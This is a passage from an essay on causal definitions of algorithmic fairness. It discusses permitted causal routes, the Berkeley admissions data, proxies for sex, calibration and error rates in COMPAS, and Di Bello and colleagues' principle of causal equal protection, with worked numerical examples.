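The criterion's strictness depends entirely on π, the set of causal routes counted as unfair. If π contains every route, the criterion reduces to counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. If π contains only the direct arrow, and the data include every mediator, it amounts to an attribute-flip test. If π is empty, every predictor passes.

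Permitting another variable can make a decision rule fail a test it would otherwise pass. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a world where women have low salaries and low impulsivity, while men have high salaries and high impulsivity. A bank approves large loans for anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everybody gets a loan and sex makes no difference. If a regulator permits the use of salary, the test holds salary fixed. Changing a woman into a man on the same low salary then makes the applicant impulsive, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank now fails the test, although it has not changed its rule. As in Ana's case, the effects of two routes had cancelled out, and holding salary fixed left only the effect through impulsivity.

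### Marking the routes

Somebody has to decide which routes belong in π, and the proposals differ over how to treat routes that nobody has considered. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two starting points. The sceptic treats every route from group to decision as discriminatory unless it passes through a "resolving variable", the paper's term for a permitted variable. The benevolent observer accepts every route unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy, such as a name.

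The sceptic and the benevolent observer would probably both accept Spanish and reject names. They disagree about inputs like the time an applicant takes to fill in an online form. The sceptic excludes such an input until someone defends it, and the benevolent observer allows it until someone objects. A learned classifier may have hundreds of these inputs, so the choice of default could matter more than any list of permitted variables.

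The benevolent approach has a practical advantage, because an auditor can change a name in an experiment but not a person's race. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore say that a predictor R avoids proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for any two values p and p′. This test covers more than changing the name entry alone, because it includes the name's effects through other features. If interviewers give lower scores to people with certain names, the predictor has to cancel that effect too.

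The sceptic's approach has a similar drawback to leaving the group out. Suppose an interview score reflects both an applicant's Spanish, which is permitted, and a prejudice that takes five points off Hispanic applicants. A predictor with access to each applicant's ethnicity can add the five points back. Kilbertus and colleagues show in a linear model that a predictor without access to the group cannot make this correction. It has to drop the interview score and loses the information the score contained about the applicant's Spanish.

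Kilbertus and colleagues label variables, while Nabi and Shpitser label whole routes. Labelling routes is more precise but much more work. If ten mediators are ordered and each can affect all the later ones, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes from group to decision, including the direct one. Kilbertus and colleagues call labelling routes "tedious in practice" and argue that labels on variables cover most relevant cases.

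The two methods can disagree when prejudice acts before a permitted variable. Suppose teachers mark Hispanic pupils down by 4 points. Pupils with lower marks go into weaker language classes, which lowers their score on a later Spanish exam by half a point for each point lost from their mark. Speaking Spanish at home adds 20 points to the exam score. A company rates applicants by adding their school mark to twice their exam score. The teachers' prejudice then lowers a Hispanic applicant's rating by 4 points through her mark and another 4 through her exam score.

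Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, a route is fair if any variable on it is permitted. If the exam is permitted, only the 4 points lost through the mark count as discrimination. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) would let a designer treat all the effects of the teachers' prejudice as unfair, including any that pass through the exam. The method infers the applicant's background variables, switches off only the unfair arrow, and recomputes everything after it. The applicant gets all 8 points back and keeps the 40 she gained from speaking Spanish at home.

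Chiappa and Gillam present this as an improvement on Nabi and Shpitser's method, which limits the unfair effect during training and then averages over the variables it affected. Averaging discards what this applicant's own mark and exam show about her. A limit on the average effect can also miss unfair treatment when it favors some people and harms others, because the effects cancel out, as they do at the bank with two loan officers. Chockler and Halpern avoid that problem by requiring that each applicant's outcome stay the same whatever her sensitive attributes, once the permitted variables are fixed.

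The disagreement over the second 4 points is moral as well as technical. The applicant speaks less Spanish than she would have without her teachers' prejudice. If the interns start work tomorrow, Chiappa and Gillam's correction credits her with Spanish that she does not have. Without the correction, the company holds the effects of her teachers' prejudice against her. Her changed-fact complaint is also a past-injustice complaint, and drawing the routes in more detail does not settle whether to uphold it.

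### Department choice at Berkeley

The standard example of a permitted variable comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, which suggested discrimination. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

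| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% of 108 | 62% of 825 |
| B | 68% of 25 | 63% of 560 |
| C | 34% of 593 | 37% of 325 |
| D | 35% of 375 | 33% of 417 |
| E | 24% of 393 | 28% of 191 |
| F | 7% of 341 | 6% of 373 |
| All six | 30% of 1,835 | 45% of 2,691 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at an only slightly lower rate in the other two. The overall gap arose because about half of the men but only 7 percent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

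We can split the gap into a direct effect of sex and an effect through department choice. If the women had applied to the same departments but each department had admitted them at its rate for men, their overall admission rate would still have been 30 percent. For these women, the direct effect was therefore close to zero, and department choice accounts for the whole gap of about 14 points.

If the men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rates, 51 percent of them would have got in instead of 45 percent, mainly because so many of them applied to department A. Freedman and colleagues instead apply each sex's admission rates to the combined mix of applications, and get 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. So the size of the direct effect depends on whose choices we hold fixed, but it doesn't disadvantage women in any of these calculations.

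These calculations show effects of sex only if nothing else influences both department choice and admission. The table does not record how well qualified the applicants were. If the women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, an unbiased department might have admitted more than 82 percent of the women.

But suppose the split is right. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect through department choice is not unfair, while Plečko and Bareinboim say only that it might be acceptable. The case for permitting it is that applicants chose their own departments, and that a department with few places has to turn most people away, whoever they are.

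There are also reasons not to treat the route through department choice as fair. Women may have avoided some departments because those departments treated women badly, or because schools had steered girls away from those subjects. In that case the arrow from sex to department choice is suspect. The arrow from department choice to admission could be suspect too, since a university decides how many places to fund in each field. A university that cut places in the departments women applied to, in order to keep women out, would still pass a test that permits this route.

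It is also unclear what kind of complaint a rejected woman has. She might say that as a man she would have applied to department A and got in. If what matters is whether she was fit for graduate study in general, that fact may be the same in both worlds, so she has an unchanged-fact complaint. If what matters is whether she was among the best applicants to a particular department, the facts differ because she applies to a different department in each world. Treating the route through department choice as fair means rejecting her complaint either way.

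The Spanish exam and department choice are permitted for different reasons. The exam measures something the job requires, even for people who had no chance to learn Spanish. Department choice is weak evidence about an applicant's merit, so the case for permitting it depends much more on whether the applicant chose freely.

### When permitted variables reveal the group

Permitting variables one at a time also allows a permitted variable to be altered so that it encodes sex. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that is allowed to use salary and to convert it from other currencies. During the conversion, the bank replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then base its decisions entirely on sex while using only a permitted variable. Chockler and Halpern would catch this by making the bank disclose how it computes each input.

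Disclosure is less effective when the proxy for sex is a combination of legitimate variables. Salary, job title, employer and working hours might each reveal little about an applicant's sex but together reveal it reliably. A flexible classifier could in effect infer which applicants are women and lower their scores. It would still pass the test, because every causal route from sex to the decision would run through permitted variables.

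Chockler and Halpern do test for combinations, but only for what the other variables add to the permitted ones. In one of their examples, men and women own pets equally often, but pet ownership is associated with salary among men and not among women. Pet ownership alone gives no information about sex, but pet ownership and salary together do, so their test would flag pet ownership as a proxy. However, the test doesn't count anything the permitted variables already reveal, so it can flag very little if the list of permitted variables is long enough.

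If sex does not help predict repayment once a bank knows the permitted variables, a classifier trained on accurate records will not make better predictions by inferring an applicant's sex from those variables. But when the recorded labels are biased against a group, as in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, inferring group membership can help the classifier predict those labels. To prevent this, a regulator would have to permit the use of salary only as evidence of ability to repay.

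### Limiting how much the group may matter

Beigang proposes a criterion that limits the size of the group's influence instead of listing routes. His example of the visually impaired driver convinced him that a protected attribute may affect a prediction when it also affects what the department is predicting. He measures each influence as a difference between the actual and the counterfactual case:

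α_{Y|a} = P(Y_a(U) | e) − P(Y_{a′}(U) | e)

Here e stands for the person's file and actual group, and Y is again the underlying fact. Beigang defines α_{Ŷ|a} in the same way for the prediction. Causal relevance fairness requires α_{Ŷ|a} ≤ α_{Y|a}, meaning that the attribute may not influence the prediction more than it influences the fact. If an impairment raises a driver's actual chance of an accident from 5 to 25 percent, it may raise the predicted chance by up to 20 percentage points, so a rise of 35 points is unfair. When the attribute has no effect on the fact, the limit is zero and the criterion coincides with counterfactual fairness.

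Beigang bases the limit on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of wrongful discrimination, in which one way to wrong people is to fail to treat them as individuals. Beigang's example is a landlord who infers from an applicant's religion that the applicant will not pay the rent, and ignores his secure job and good references. The landlord gives too much weight to group membership and too little to the applicant's own conduct.

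This approach deals better with cases where group membership is inferred from other variables. If a bank infers an applicant's sex from permitted variables and lowers her score because of it, sex will influence the prediction more than it influences repayment, no matter how many permitted variables carry that influence. The approach also gives the intuitive answer about the French student, because ethnicity affects fluency at least as much as it affects the result of an accurate exam.

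But the criterion sets only an upper limit on an attribute's influence, with no minimum. Suppose the 30 points that Ana's recruiter gives her for speaking Spanish match its value to the company. Being Hispanic then makes her 30 points more suitable but raises her rating by only 20. The rating passes because 20 is below the limit, even though the missing 10 points are due to prejudice. Beigang allows predictions to understate an attribute's effect because this can help a disadvantaged group, as affirmative action does, but understating the effect hurts the group when the attribute is an advantage.

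The criterion also accepts effects that injustice produced. Beigang regards ethnicity as causally irrelevant to crime, because differences in crime rates between ethnic groups disappear once researchers control for certain socioeconomic factors. That would show that ethnicity has no direct effect, but if discrimination made one group poorer and poverty raised its crime rate, ethnicity would still have an indirect effect. Beigang's formula counts the total effect. Under the criterion, the burglar whose poverty led him to crime would then have no complaint, provided the court did not exaggerate the connection.

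### When injustice shaped a permitted variable

In *Just Machines*, Castro describes a school district that wants to hire effective teachers. It looks at how much its past teachers raised their pupils' test scores, finds that graduates of certain colleges did best, and interviews only graduates of those colleges. But minority teachers in the district tend to work in schools with more minority pupils, which get less money, and poor funding makes test scores hard to raise. The colleges whose graduates did best are not diverse. Although a teacher's college seems a reasonable thing to consider, Castro concludes that the district has introduced an unfairness into its hiring that was not there before.

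A defender of permitted variables has a good answer here, which is that the district should withdraw its permission because the college is a poor guide to teaching ability. The college predicts the recorded label, gains in test scores, which partly measures school funding. A rejected minority teacher may be just as good at teaching as she would have been in another group. If so, she has an unchanged-fact complaint, which better measurement would support.

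The answer fails when the variable is accurate. Chockler and Halpern discuss a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because graduates of those universities have done best in the past, a preference that disproportionately excludes African-American applicants. Suppose those universities really do teach budget analysis better, and that unequal schooling kept many Black applicants out of them. University rank is then as relevant to the job as the Spanish exam, so the government may use it if relevance is enough. Requiring a permitted variable to have a just history as well would rule out university rank, but it would also stop many employers from relying on education, experience or income, since injustice has affected all three to some degree.

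A compromise would be to permit such a variable only when the decision-maker cannot manage without it. Chockler and Halpern borrow this standard, "business necessity", from American discrimination law. They expect banks to make the case to a regulator, for example by showing that without salary data their decisions would be so bad that they would stop lending. Plečko and Bareinboim also use the standard, measuring how much of a disparity comes from mechanisms that necessity does not cover, though someone must first decide what is necessary.

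### Who grants permission

All of these proposals rely on human judgment, rather than the causal model, to decide which variables are permitted. Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the "gold standard" and call the choice of unfair routes a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be fair for selecting construction workers but unfair for selecting accountants, even though the causal graph is the same. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and the context. Chockler and Halpern give the final decision to the regulator and expect groups who disagree to go to court.

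It matters who decides which variables are permitted, because a company that chose its own could pass almost any test. A regulator is more independent, but its approval does not make a variable fair. The test is still useful because whoever grants permission must name the variable, and the result shows how much of a disparity depends on it. At Berkeley, an auditor who permits department choice finds almost no unfair effect on the women who applied to the six departments, while an auditor who does not permit it finds an effect of about 14 percentage points. The two auditors can agree on every admission figure and every arrow in the graph, and disagree only about whether the university was entitled to let department choice count.

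## The view that the underlying fact must be held fixed

A regulator who lists permitted variables has to defend each of them. Di Bello and colleagues permit only one, the underlying fact. On their view, group membership may affect a verdict only by affecting whether the defendant is guilty, so equally innocent people should face equal risks of conviction. They reach this view by correcting classification parity, a simpler standard that compares how often a classifier makes mistakes in each group.

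### Why the student's complaint fails

A classifier satisfies classification parity if its false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in every group. The false-positive rate is the share of true negatives, such as innocent defendants, whom the classifier marks as positive. The false-negative rate is the share of true positives, such as guilty defendants, whom it marks as negative. For false positives, the requirement is

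P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0).

The professor who grades two sections by the same criteria violates it. Long gives numbers for the case and treats a B as the positive result.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the professor gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
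| False-B rate | 10% (2 of 20) | 40% (4 of 10) |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the professor would have graded him by the same criteria there. Long argues that if a gap between two groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that the gap makes the procedure unfair.

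Long then changes the example so that the professor grades section 1 a little more harshly and gives 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. The false-B rate in section 1 becomes 15 percent, still well below 40 percent. Yet Filbert should now be glad to be in section 2, where the grading is more reliable.

Long puts Filbert's risk at 20 percent in both sections, because one in five of the professor's Bs is wrong in each. Filbert could object that he was asking how often a paper that deserves an A gets a B. But that figure is also an average over other students' papers. It is higher in section 2 because more of the A papers there look like B papers, but Filbert's own paper would have looked the same in either section. His complaint is therefore false whichever percentage we call his risk.

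The numbers have a small flaw because only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. In section 1, 18 of the professor's 20 As are correct, but in section 2 only 6 of 10 are. This doesn't damage the argument, because if As and Bs were both right 80 percent of the time in both sections, the false-B rates would be about 7 and 47 percent, an even wider gap.

Long also objects to the remedy. To equalise the rates, the professor would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, though nobody in either section deserves a different grade. Or suppose a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, and Black applicants have a higher rearrest rate. Equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black applicants, so some of them would get nothing while white applicants with the same risk got the money.

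### Rooms, coins and calibration

Filbert's section contained more B papers, but error rates can also mislead when the groups do not differ in the underlying fact, as Brian Hedden (2021) shows in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then enter one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

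| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 0.75 chance, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a 0.6 chance, 10 with 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Half the coins in each room land heads, but the coins in room B are closer to even, so they are harder to predict. The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria of fairness on this example and finds that the predictor violates ten of them. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

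The remaining criterion is calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the people in each group with a given score, the share who turn out positive equals that score. Long explains why this matters with a risk score of 8 that means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 then detains Black defendants on weaker grounds.

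Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that a judge can use calibration to decide what to believe about a defendant, but not what to do. Her example is a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks the baby is almost certainly healthy, but recommends the shots because untreated rabies is fatal. Long agrees that a calibrated score is not enough, since someone still has to set the threshold for acting on it.

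COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race, as Northpointe pointed out. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had a score that ProPublica counted as high risk. Unequal rates of the predicted outcome are enough to produce such a gap, as in the professor's two sections.

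But Hedden's rooms example does not show that COMPAS is fair. As Hedden stresses, a person's room has no influence on their coin, whereas race influences many of the features that go into a risk score.

### A biased jury with equal error rates

Equal error rates can also hide bias. Di Bello and colleagues adapt an example from Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel in which a jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white defendants. Prosecutors are biased too, and bring Black people to trial even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the jury convicts Black defendants on moderate or strong evidence but white defendants only on strong evidence. The innocent defendants might then look like this:

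| Evidence | Innocent Black defendants | Innocent white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90, all acquitted | None brought to trial |
| Moderate | 8, all convicted | 45, all acquitted |
| Strong | 2, both convicted | 5, all convicted |
| False-conviction rate | 10% (10 of 100) | 10% (5 of 50) |

The rates are equal because the prosecutors have charged many Black defendants on evidence so weak that even this jury acquits them. But the jury would have acquitted the eight Black defendants convicted on moderate evidence if they had been white. These eight would be innocent whether Black or white, so they have unchanged-fact complaints. The ninety who faced weak evidence have a complaint against the prosecutors, who would not have charged them if they had been white.

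### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman accepts that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but argues that they are a reason to suspect unfairness. She compares the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate between groups. Suppose juries demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt before convicting white defendants, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Mistakes would then tend to be false acquittals for white defendants and false convictions for Black defendants. So a difference in the ratios may arise because the institution takes wrongful convictions less seriously in one group.

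On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman warns that these ratios could be misleading, because error rates combine clear cases with doubtful ones. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, a fair court would release nearly all of them, and its ratio would change even though its standard of proof had not. Hedden's two rooms have ratios of 3 and 1, although the predictor applies the same standard in both.

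For Hellman, then, unequal ratios are a reason to check whether the records exaggerate crime in one group and whether the classifier perpetuates an earlier injustice. The strength of that reason depends on the groups. Section 2 has no history of mistreatment, so Filbert's figures give little cause for suspicion, but a similar gap between Black and white defendants gives much more. This is a reasonable use of error rates, provided that nobody treats equal rates as proof of fairness, since an auditor who did so would have cleared the biased jury.

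### From error rates to individual risks

The eight defendants' race affected their verdicts, whereas Filbert's section had no effect on his grade. To capture this difference, an earlier version of Di Bello and colleagues' paper uses individual risks instead of group error rates. It starts from equal protection, a principle that Di Bello and the philosopher Collin O'Neil developed for criminal trials. The principle requires that innocent people face equal risks of conviction, whatever protected group they belong to.

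We can picture each innocent defendant's trial as the toss of a weighted coin, where the weight is the probability of conviction given the best information reasonably available to the people who design the system. A court that uses the same coin for everyone satisfies equal protection. The biased jury violates equal protection, even though the error rates are equal, because the coin it uses for Black defendants is more likely to land on conviction.

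But a person's risk depends on how we describe her. Consider the court that treats youth as evidence of guilt in a county where Muslims are, on average, younger than Christians. A Muslim and a Christian of the same age face the same risk, and comparing them seems right. Now consider a court that treats low income as evidence of guilt in a society where employers discriminate against a minority. People with the same income also face the same risk, but comparing them hides the employers' discrimination.

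Di Bello and colleagues resolve the problem by asking what the group causes. Religion doesn't make anyone younger, so we should hold age fixed when we change a defendant's religion. Minority status does lower people's incomes, so income should change with it. They call the resulting principle causal equal protection. It says that nobody should face a higher risk of misclassification because of a protected attribute. For innocent people, its formula is

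P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(Y = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(Y = 0)).

This is the formula for classification parity with each observation replaced by an intervention. Setting the group instead of observing it removes mere correlations, such as the one between religion and age. Setting Y to 0 removes any effect that group membership has through guilt. The same formula with Y set to 1 covers guilty people.

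The principle does not depend on whether a causal route is itself unjust. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a racial group whose members avoid the "rat race" for cultural reasons and so earn less. The arrow from race to income might be acceptable under a criterion for chosen routes. But if a court treated low income as evidence of guilt, innocent members of this group would face a higher risk of conviction. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the unfairness lies in the unequal risk. This seems right for trials, because someone who chooses a modest life hasn't agreed to a greater chance of wrongful imprisonment. The case is weaker for loans, since someone who chooses to earn less can expect to borrow less. Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far their argument extends beyond trials.

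Because only the total effect matters, a court may use race to cancel out a bias. Suppose segregation has left more Black people living near high-crime areas, so that witnesses more often see innocent Black people close to a crime scene. If witnesses report seeing 80 percent of guilty defendants, 8 percent of innocent Black defendants and 4 percent of innocent white defendants, a report is ten times as likely for a guilty Black defendant as for an innocent one, and twenty times as likely for a guilty white defendant as for an innocent one. Di Bello and colleagues would have the court give the report less weight against a Black defendant than against a white one.

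However, weighing the report accurately does not guarantee equal risks of wrongful conviction. If the court convicted on any report that was at least fifteen times as likely given guilt as given innocence, it would convict 4 percent of the innocent white defendants and none of the innocent Black ones. The court would have to choose the size of the adjustment specifically to equalise the risks.

Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. A court with two judges as one-sided as the bank's two loan officers would satisfy it. Di Bello and colleagues could answer that every innocent defendant faces the same 50 percent risk before the court assigns a judge at random. But that answer will not satisfy a defendant who already knows which judge is hearing his case.

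### Evidence from before and after the fact

The principle treats a court that relies on footprints very differently from one that relies on income. Footprints are diagnostic evidence, meaning an effect of the underlying fact, because the burglary produced them. Low income is predictive evidence, meaning a cause of the underlying fact, if poverty makes people more likely to commit burglary. Suppose that group membership affects guilt in both cases:

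- Footprints court: group → guilt → footprints → verdict. In group 1, 30 percent of people are guilty, and in group 0, 10 percent are. The court flags 90 percent of guilty people and 10 percent of innocent people, whatever their group.
- Income court: group → income → guilt, and income → verdict. In group 1, 60 percent of people have low incomes, and in group 0, 20 percent do. Of those with low incomes 30 percent offend, and of everyone else 10 percent do. The court flags everyone with a low income.

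| | Footprints, group 1 | Footprints, group 0 | Income, group 1 | Income, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| Flagged | 34% | 18% | 60% | 20% |
| Flagged among innocent people | 10% | 10% | 54% | 16% |
| Guilty among flagged people | 79% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The footprints court flags members of group 1 almost twice as often as members of the other group, but an innocent person faces the same risk of being flagged in either group. In the income court, innocent members of group 1 face more than three times the risk that innocent members of the other group do. Di Bello and colleagues therefore call the footprints court fair and the income court unfair. Both courts would fail a counterfactual fairness test, since group membership changes their flag rates.

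A calibration test gives the opposite result. When the income court flags someone, the chance of guilt is 30 percent in either group, whereas for the footprints court it is 79 percent in group 1 and 50 percent in group 0. An auditor who checked only whether flags were equally reliable across groups would approve the income court, which punishes poverty. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that counterfactual fairness can coincide with equal error rates or with calibration, depending on the causal structure behind the data.

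Diagnostic evidence can also be biased, as when accurate witnesses testify only against Black defendants. Di Bello and colleagues think this bias is easier to correct, because the court can discount the effect of race and keep what the evidence shows about guilt. With income, the effect of race is mixed with the information used for prediction, so removing it also makes the prediction less accurate. In their short 2023 paper, *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, they accept that someone has to weigh the unfairness of predictive evidence against this loss of accuracy.

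Di Bello and colleagues also try to classify physical matches as diagnostic. Suppose a burglar leaves a size 10 footprint, a size more common among men. They argue that sex affects the verdict only through the crime, because a size 10 foot becomes incriminating only once a burglar has left a print of that size. But their graph seems to lack an arrow, because an innocent man with size 10 feet also matches the print, and he would not have matched it with smaller feet. If most burglars are men, innocent men will match prints from burglaries more often than innocent women, and part of their extra risk comes from their sex. Since Di Bello and colleagues find this evidence unobjectionable, they need some other reason for allowing it.

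A larger difficulty arises when the fact lies in the future. A burglary leaves evidence such as footprints, but all evidence about a future loan default is predictive. Setting Y to 0 therefore changes none of the evidence, and the formula reduces to the requirement of equal averages that Kusner and colleagues rejected as too weak. In lending, holding the fact fixed doesn't protect the bank from changed-fact complaints. If group membership lowers incomes and the bank refuses people with low incomes, the bank fails the test, no matter how well income predicts repayment.

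The bank could avoid this result by redescribing the underlying fact as the ability to afford the payments now, which would make a payslip diagnostic evidence of it. The Spanish exam is an easier case, because the company wants interns who already speak Spanish, and their answers are an effect of their fluency. But whoever defines the underlying fact has much the same power as the regulator who lists permitted variables.

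### Two ways to hold the fact fixed

In the short paper, Di Bello and colleagues describe their principle as "counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable". An auditor could apply it in two ways. She could select people who are actually innocent, change their group, and let everything that group membership affects change too, including whether they are innocent. Or she could change their group but hold their innocence fixed.

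The difference matters for the footprints court. Suppose that moving someone from group 1 to group 0 never makes an innocent person guilty or lowers anyone's income. In every 100 members of group 1, 30 are guilty. Of those 30, 10 would also have been guilty in group 0, and the other 20 would have been innocent. If guilt can change with group, the court would have flagged 9 of the 10 and 2 of the 20, a total of 11 of the 30 (37 percent). The table shows what share of each set of people the court would flag.

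| Members of group 1 | As they are | In group 0, guilt free to change | In group 0, guilt kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprints court, innocent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Footprints court, guilty | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| Income court, innocent | 54% | 18% | 18% |
| Income court, guilty | 82% | 27% | 27% |

The income court fails whether or not guilt is held fixed, because it looks only at income, which holding guilt fixed doesn't affect. The footprints court passes only if guilt is held fixed. If guilt can change, the burglar can again complain that the court would probably not have convicted him in the other group. Verdicts also change for some innocent people in group 0. The court flags 10 percent of them, but would have flagged 28 percent had they been in group 1, where some would have committed burglary.

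The formula with do(Y = 0) solves the problem for the footprints court because it makes everyone innocent in both worlds. But this includes people who are actually guilty, so for the income court the formula compares 60 percent with 20 percent, the shares with low incomes in the whole population, instead of 54 with 18. Di Bello and colleagues observe that, measured this way, predictive evidence exposes innocent and guilty people to the same risk. This is true under the intervention, but income is still informative about actual guilt, since the income court flags 82 percent of the guilty people in group 1 and 54 percent of the innocent.

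Keeping guilt the same also requires us to imagine something odd: that the burglar grew up in circumstances in which he would probably not have broken in, but broke in anyway. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) avoids this by requiring equal predictions only where a person's actual and counterfactual outcomes match. In the footprints court, this criterion covers the ten members of group 1 who would have been guilty in either group, and the court flags them at the same rate in both worlds. It excludes the other twenty. But nobody can observe which ten of the thirty it covers.

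### Dividing an error-rate gap by its causes

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, combine the two ways of fixing the fact. They select people by their actual outcome and keep that outcome the same in the imagined world. This lets them divide a gap in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Let M stand for the other features the classifier uses, and write M(a, y) for the values they would have with the group set to a and the fact set to y. For people with actual group a and actual fact y, the parts are:

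- Direct: P(Ŷ(a′, M(a, y)) = 1 | a, y) − P(Ŷ(a, M(a, y)) = 1 | a, y). Only the group that the classifier sees changes.
- Indirect: P(Ŷ(a, M(a′, y)) = 1 | a, y) − P(Ŷ(a, M(a, y)) = 1 | a, y). Only the features that the group affects change.
- Spurious: P(Ŷ(a, M(a, y)) = 1 | a′, y) − P(Ŷ(a, M(a, y)) = 1 | a, y). Both sets of people have group a, so any remaining difference comes from something the group did not cause.

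Zhang and Bareinboim prove that these parts account for the whole gap, as long as the indirect and spurious parts are measured in the opposite direction from the direct one. In the county where Muslims are younger, the whole gap is spurious, so a complaint about religion is false. In the income court, innocent people in group 1 face a risk 38 percentage points higher than those in group 0. About 36 of these points come from the effect of group on income. The other 2 are spurious and arise because selecting only innocent people leaves slightly different mixes of background traits in the two groups.

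The division also shows what can go wrong when designers equalise error rates without looking at causes. Using artificial data, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one classifier, then another that had to halve the first one's false-positive gap. The gap fell from about 48 points to 24 with no loss of accuracy, but the direct effect of group membership rose from 38 points to 62. In the second classifier, greater direct discrimination offset other differences, much as the prosecutors' bias offset the jury's. When Zhang and Bareinboim instead halved each part separately, the total gap was again 24 points, the direct effect fell to 19, and accuracy fell only from 90.4 to 90.1 percent. The experiment proves that the problem can occur, though artificial data can't show how common it is.

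They had more trouble with real records from the COMPAS dispute. Their estimation method could not measure the direct effect of race in classifiers that used prior convictions, which are among the most obvious predictors of reoffending and which their graph treats as a cause of it. They therefore had to leave prior convictions out. The resulting classifier had almost no direct effect and was right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for an unrestricted classifier that used everything.

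Other researchers use similar names for different ideas. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022), "counterfactual equalized odds" compares error rates in predicting the outcome patients would have had without treatment. It does not involve changing anyone's group.

### When injustice caused the difference in guilt

Suppose that discrimination in hiring explains why 30 percent of group 1 but only 10 percent of group 0 commit burglary. Discrimination has then led 20 of every 100 members of group 1 to commit burglary. The footprints court convicts 18 of these 20, but would have convicted only 2 of them if all 20 had belonged to group 0. Di Bello and colleagues still consider the court fair. In their view, the 18 people's complaint is against society, as the burglar's was.

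The same discrimination lowers incomes, and on their view a court that treated low income as evidence of guilt would be unfair. So a past injustice counts against the court if it produces misleading evidence, but not if it produces actual crime. This distinction is reasonable because the innocent poor defendant would go to prison for something discrimination did to her, whereas the burglar goes to prison for something he did, even if discrimination made it more likely. A court that tried to undo the effect of discrimination on guilt would have to acquit people it knew had broken into someone's home, and the victims may well belong to the same group.

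This reason applies only when the fact is something a person did, unlike fluency, illness or the ability to repay a loan. An accurate exam treats the applicant whose prejudiced teachers held back her Spanish like anyone else with the same fluency, and causal equal protection gives her no complaint against the company. The company can say that it needs interns who speak Spanish, but it can't say that she is responsible for her weaker Spanish, as a court can say that the burglar is responsible for the burglary.

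Di Bello and colleagues assume that fairness means treating people alike when they are alike in the underlying fact. In the earlier version of their paper, they acknowledge that this is controversial when biased social structures produced the facts, but they set the controversy aside. Their principle therefore cannot show that changed-fact complaints are illegitimate, because it already excludes any effect that passes through the fact. That exclusion is easier to defend in a criminal trial, where the burglar could have chosen not to break in, than in the case of an applicant who had no say in which Spanish class she joined.

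## The view that changing a person's race in thought is ill-defined

Counterfactual fairness, the criteria for chosen routes and causal equal protection all rely on an imagined world in which someone belongs to another group. Some critics argue that when the group is a race, nobody can say what that world would contain. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls the usual counterfactual model of discrimination wrong because it treats race like a drug in a medical trial, which researchers could give to some "otherwise identical units" and withhold from others.

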